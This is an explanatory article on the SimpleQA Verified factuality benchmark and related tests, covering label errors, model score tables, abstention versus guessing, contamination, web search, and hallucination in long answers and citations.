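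The new instructions are also clearer about hedging. A reply may mention several candidate answers, but it must choose one, and the grader judges that one. A reply that never chooses is graded "not attempted", so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses until one is right. The grader should ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer.

The grading is still lenient on vague numbers. If the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000, "100k" is graded as incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded as not attempted, which lowers the F-score less.

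### How many questions were faulty?

The two source checks removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. OpenAI had estimated an error rate of about 3%. The figures measure different things, partly because choosing questions that models miss also raises the share of bad labels.

Good evidence of this comes from image recognition, where researchers have built difficult tests in a similar way. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined tests made of images that a model had misclassified. On one of them, 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images that checkers had flagged as mislabeled.

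But concentration can't explain the whole gap. A 3% error rate implies about 130 faulty questions in all of SimpleQA. Even if all of them had survived the earlier steps, there would have been fewer than the 145 that Google removed from a subset little more than a quarter the size of the full test.

Part of the difference arises because Google removed questions when sources disagreed, even if OpenAI's answer was defensible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores before and after the checks imply that it had matched the reference answer on roughly a third of the 145 questions, so many of those labels were probably not simply wrong. But Google also corrected some answers without removing the question, and the 12% doesn't include those. The true share of faulty questions in SimpleQA is probably between 3% and 12%.

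The corrected set may still contain errors. In an early version of the paper, one of the six examples in a table asked for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and gave the answer as 33.7738, which is the city's longitude. Lilongwe lies about 14 degrees south of the equator, so with that wording a model that gave the correct latitude would have been marked wrong. The revised paper asks for the longitude instead, but the change doesn't show whether the mistake was ever in the dataset itself.

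Models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, which suggests that few errors remain in the answer key. But Google used models with search to clean that key, so this is not an independent check.

### The September 2025 results

Google tested 13 models without tools and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade all their answers. The figures in the table are percentages, except for the F-score. The incorrect column is calculated from the published accuracy and share of questions attempted.

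| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 | 33.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
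| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 66.1 | 36.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 24.2 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2 | 73.8 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 |

With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. GPT-5 and o3 are too close to rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 4.4 points above GPT-5's, which is about the margin of error for the difference between two independent samples of this size. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes the margin smaller, so Gemini's lead is probably real.

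Claude Opus 4 ranks seventh by F-score because it attempted only 35.5% of the questions. When it answered, it was right 54.1% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it gave wrong answers to a smaller share of all the questions than any other model in the table. If each wrong answer lost the model one point, Claude Opus 4 would rank fourth, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3. It would overtake Gemini at a penalty of about 1.3 points, but both models would then score below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

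### Scores after September 2025

Google released its next large model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for it, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same comparison. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* cited the result as great progress on factual accuracy and described the model as having "a high degree of reliability". The claim of progress is fair, but judging reliability also requires knowing how many of the remaining 27.9% of questions the model answered wrongly rather than declined, which accuracy alone doesn't show. If Gemini 3 Pro abstained as rarely as Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave a wrong answer to more than a quarter of the questions.

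Google's November 2025 launch table for Gemini 3 Pro also listed 34.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the company DeepSeek, gives a broader comparison, also using accuracy. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download.

| Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy |
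|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, max | 57.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 45.3 |
| GLM-5.1, thinking | 38.1 |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 36.9 |

In Google's tests, GPT-5 scored 50.9% and GPT-5.1 scored 34.9%, and in DeepSeek's table GPT-5.4 scored 45.3%. OpenAI's newer models may have stored fewer facts or declined more questions, or the testers may have used different settings. The lower scores are hard to interpret because DeepSeek published its prompt for mathematics questions but not for SimpleQA Verified, and it gave no abstention rates.

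DeepSeek's results also complicate the earlier finding that reasoning adds little on this kind of test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0% with reasoning off, 46.2% at the high setting and 57.9% at the maximum. The smaller V4-Flash scored 23.1%, 28.9% and 34.1% at the same settings. Both models' gains from off to maximum are well beyond sampling error, whereas o3 had scored about 49% on SimpleQA at every setting. Long reasoning might help a model recall facts it can't produce straight away, or it might just make the model more willing to guess, and there is no way to tell which without abstention rates.

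DeepSeek attributed the difference between Pro and Flash to size, since a model with more parameters can retain more knowledge from pretraining. This fits the pattern in OpenAI's and Google's 2025 models.

By December 2026 newer versions had replaced all six models in the table, and some developers had dropped the test from their main comparisons. Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which also covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, has no SimpleQA Verified scores. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) reproduces the published results for DeepSeek's August update to V4-Pro, which mostly cover coding and tasks that require tools and don't include SimpleQA Verified either. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page still listed the benchmark in September 2026, though.

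### Why Epoch AI tells models to guess

Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself so it can choose which models to include. It uses Google's grading instructions but reports accuracy instead of the F-score, because accuracy is easier to interpret. Until August 2026, it gave each model only the question.

The scores reflected both what a model could recall and how willing it was to answer. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. A model that declines 82% of the questions can't score above 18%, however much it knows.

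On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began adding a short instruction to the questions. Generality Labs had recommended this and helped develop and test the instruction, which begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and states that wrong answers carry no penalty. Epoch AI chose the wording after testing 12 models on all 1,000 questions, with nine versions of the instruction and with none. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions they declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI then retired the scores measured without the instruction.

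In the terms used by Kalai and colleagues, Epoch AI now states a confidence threshold of zero. Its scores are therefore a better measure of parametric knowledge, since a model that tends to abstain no longer loses points for facts it could have recalled. But they no longer measure how often a model abstains by default, so a model that would normally decline to answer and one that would normally make up an answer can get the same score. The choice between accuracy and F-score also matters little now, because the two are equal when a model attempts every question.

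The large swing also makes it hard to compare two SimpleQA Verified scores unless both testers disclose their prompts. For instance, Sonnet 4.5's 29.3% in Google's table may reflect its caution as much as its knowledge.

Epoch AI's page on the test also has the label "Verified" above the description. This is probably a verdict on the benchmark rather than part of its name. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI had started auditing AI benchmarks, and the audits sort them into "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". A benchmark rated "verified" could still have a few wrong answers in its key.

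### Contamination

SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since October 2024, so they can end up in models' training data. A test of recall is especially vulnerable to this problem, called contamination, because a model that has memorized the answer key gives the same answers as one that learned the facts elsewhere.

Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified. It does not name any other models it suspects.

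Google's corrections don't protect against contamination, because all 1,000 questions come from the public set. They could help expose it, though. If a model keeps giving an answer from OpenAI's key that Google has since corrected, it may have learned that answer from the test. But the model could also have read the same mistaken web page as OpenAI's trainers. A private set of new questions written to the same rules would be a stronger check, because a model that had memorized the public answers would do much worse on it.

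## What web search changed, and what short questions leave out

Most SimpleQA questions become easy once a model can search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of them right from memory, while GPT-4o Search Preview, a version with web search, got 90%. Web search raised gpt-5-thinking's score from 55% to 95.1%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites both search scores as evidence that SimpleQA is largely saturated for models that can browse. Perplexity reported 93.9% for its Deep Research product in February 2025. OpenAI and Perplexity both sell AI products that search the web, so they benefit from high scores.

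The scores are high because OpenAI's trainers found the answers on the web, usually on Wikipedia, and a model that searches does the same. The third trainer matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time, so gpt-5-thinking with search does about as well as a person with search.

Faulty labels also limit the score. Fan and colleagues use OpenAI's estimate that 3% of questions are faulty, which would put the ceiling near 97%. A model with web search can still match a wrong label if it finds the same mistaken page as the trainer. It could also find a copy of the public answer key, which would raise its score without showing how well it searches.

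Search also narrows the gap between models' scores. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test modelled on OpenAI's, compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-3B, a very small open model. Their F-scores were 42.4 points apart without search results, but only 9.3 points apart when both models received search results along with the question. It therefore makes sense that Google reserves SimpleQA Verified for models without tools.

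### Questions that take more than one search

In April 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers started with a fact and built a question from several loose clues to it, so that no single search would find the answer. GPT-4o with browsing got 1.9% right. Deep Research, an OpenAI system trained to spend many minutes searching, got 51.5%, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent reached 68.9% that July.

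Google's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, lets researchers compare recall and search in the same models. Its four parts test how well models recall facts, search, answer questions about images, and stay faithful to a supplied document. The search part gives every model the same search tool. One of its questions, quoted in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify from details of their careers.

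*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models. The table shows the accuracy of seven of them on the recall and search parts, with margins of error of about two points either way.

| Model | Recall | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 29.0 | 74.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |
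| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 |

In these results, a model's recall score doesn't predict its search score well. GPT-5 mini scores 47 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall but 4 points above it on search. Across all 15 models, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.5, which drops to about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, the leader on both. Part of the reason is that GPT-5 mini and the Claude models often decline to answer from memory, which lowers their recall accuracy. With a search tool, they can look up the answer instead.

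Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that by March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both parts, with 78.9% on recall and 85.6% on search.

### The same facts in a longer answer

People often ask chatbots for explanations or summaries, in which one reply states many facts. OpenAI left open whether accuracy on short answers would carry over to these longer replies. The most direct test is SLAQ, introduced in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025). It covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from among the most viewed pages and half from among the least viewed. For each topic, a model wrote five factual questions and one long request that called for all five facts. The researchers gave the 3,000 short questions and the 600 long requests separately to 16 open models.

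Almost all the models were more accurate on short questions than in long answers. Nearly every model got 73% to 78% of the facts either right in both formats or wrong in both. When the results differed, the model was usually right on the short question and wrong in the long answer. Within the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

Grading errors probably inflate the mismatch. The autorater disagreed with a human annotator on 8.0% of the short answers and 5.2% of the long ones. If those errors were independent, they would make about 12% of consistent facts look inconsistent. Another possible explanation for the drop from the first fact to the fifth is that a question writer working through an article tends to start with its best-known facts.

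Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found "momentum" in models' accuracy. After four correct facts in a row, a model got the next one right 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three errors in a row, its accuracy fell to 24%. They interpret this as errors causing further errors. Some of the effect must reflect the topic, though, because a model that knows a lot about Einstein will get several Einstein facts right in a row.

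All 16 models had only 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the size of these effects may not carry over to frontier models. The most important finding for SimpleQA is that a model that can recall a fact in a short answer may still get it wrong when it has four other facts to deal with.

OpenAI's tests of long answers cover larger models. For GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts from two public tests. LongFact asks for detailed accounts of particular things, such as people and places, or of broad concepts, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. o3 split each reply into separate claims and checked them on the web. The table gives the percentage of claims that were wrong, taken from OpenAI's published charts for replies written with and without browsing.

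| Test | gpt-5-thinking, browsing | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | o3, browsing | o3, no browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| LongFact, objects | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| FActScore | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 24.2 |

SimpleQA accuracy doesn't show how much these two models differ in how often they make errors in longer writing. In OpenAI's August 2025 results, their SimpleQA accuracy differed by one percentage point and their error rates by six. In biographies written without browsing, o3's error rate was more than six times the other model's.

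The likely reason is that a SimpleQA question requires a specific fact, whereas a model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of. Long answers therefore test whether a model omits claims it is unsure of, as well as what it knows. This also explains why gpt-5-thinking could be wrong on 40% of SimpleQA questions but on under 4% of its claims in biographies, since notable people are well documented and the model chose what to mention.

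On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing on, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's replies and 22.0% of o3's. A model could also lower its error rate by writing very little, but that explains little of the difference here, since gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per reply and o3 made 7.7. These error rates depend on a grader that agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

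### Longer conversations and citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to stay difficult for models with search. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. In every area except programming, the grader checks claims against the sources that the tested model cites.

A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In the paper's example of the second failure, a model cited OpenAI's SimpleQA paper correctly but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time. To catch such errors, the grader fetches the full text of the source, including PDFs. In programming, the grader looks instead for invented packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole reply.

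The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that were tested both with and without search. The rate is the share of checked claims that failed for the first three subjects, and the share of replies that failed for programming.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
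| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

In these rates, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong source to it. A model without search has to cite from memory, which is harder than stating the fact, so the 60% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't mean that 60% of what it wrote was false.

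The results with search are more informative, because a model with search can look at its sources. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally much less, from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The models could therefore find the right paper but not read it. SimpleQA rarely exposes this problem, because its answers are short facts that usually appear on an ordinary web page.

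Outside programming, hallucination rates also rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later, which suggests the models were building on their own mistakes. In programming the rate fell, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, and the models declined to answer far more often than they did in long answers. A model's abstention rate on SimpleQA may therefore overstate how cautious it will be when writing an essay. The models were also better at declining questions about invented artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. The researchers suspect that the training data contains enough traces of real items to make the models more likely to guess.

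### The case for a narrow test

Checking long answers takes a lot of time. To validate the HalluHard grader, two postgraduates spent about ten hours on ten replies containing just over 120 claims. They agreed on 92.5% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim, and the automatic grader agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. A SimpleQA grader only has to compare a few words with a reference answer, and OpenAI's spot check found very few mistakes.

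Wrong answers to short questions are also easier to diagnose. If a model gives the wrong year on SimpleQA without tools, it either couldn't recall the year or guessed. A failed claim on HalluHard may instead come from a bad search, an unreadable PDF or an error carried over from an earlier reply.

Recall still matters. ChatGPT browses by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests from developers' own software do not use browsing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model needs some knowledge to search well. If it doesn't recognize an acronym in a question, it may search for the wrong thing. The FACTS results suggest that the advantage of this knowledge is limited, since GPT-5 mini searched well with very little recall. Jackson and colleagues also think that models with modest knowledge may suit work with search tools, provided they recognize what they don't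 know.

### Tests that changed one thing at a time

Chinese SimpleQA, from Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, uses the same grades as OpenAI's SimpleQA but asks its questions in Chinese. It has 3,000 questions on 6 topics and 99 subtopics. Models wrote most of the questions from sources such as Wikipedia, and people checked them. To remove easy questions, a filter dropped any that four models, each from a different developer, all answered correctly. This removed about 37% of the 10,000 questions in the first batch, which is a rough guide to how many ordinary factual questions such a filter removes.

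OpenAI's o1-preview did best of the 41 models, with 63.8% correct, just ahead of Doubao-pro-32k, from the Chinese company ByteDance, with 61.9%. On questions about Chinese culture, Doubao had an F-score of 61.8, compared with 45.7 for o1-preview. An English test like SimpleQA would not show that advantage. He and colleagues' other findings were much the same as OpenAI's. Within a model family, larger models scored higher and were better calibrated, and all the models they checked for calibration were overconfident when they stated a confidence above 50%. They also found that the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot usually made it less accurate on these questions.

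Other researchers adapted the format further in 2025. *SimpleVQA* asks short factual questions about images, and *KoSimpleQA* covers Korean culture.

Unlike SimpleQA, the recall part of FACTS draws its 2,104 questions from topics that have interested many users, although Cheng and colleagues chose the least popular eligible topics to keep the test hard. They filtered the questions with open models, and the launch table ranks only commercial ones, so the filter is less likely to have put any particular ranked model at a disadvantage. Half the questions are private, which guards against the contamination that threatens SimpleQA.

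AA-Omniscience changed the scoring. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. In the main score, which runs from −100 to 100, each wrong answer loses one point, as in the penalty scheme from OpenAI's original paper. A fourth grade, "partially correct", neither gains nor loses points and is for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8.

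At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a version without the questions most models had learned to answer. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Contamination looks like a small problem so far, since scores across 86 models were on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

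Artificial Analysis calculates the test's hallucination rate by dividing incorrect answers by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including partially correct answers and abstentions. OpenAI divides by all questions instead. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, so its hallucination rate is 40% by OpenAI's definition and 89% by Artificial Analysis's.

Among the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also makes far more errors. Claude has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46, so it must answer about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini's hallucination rate of 11% and score of 54 imply that it gets about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. Claude would lead if the penalty were below about half a point per error.

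Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its general ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for 5%. This is close to the leaderboard reform Kalai and colleagues asked for. But a model's hallucination rate can get worse when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 50% (25 errors out of the 50 questions it didn't get right). If it then answers the 25 declined questions correctly, it makes the same number of errors, but its rate rises to 100%. In the general ranking, the higher hallucination rate would exactly cancel the gain from 25 more correct answers.
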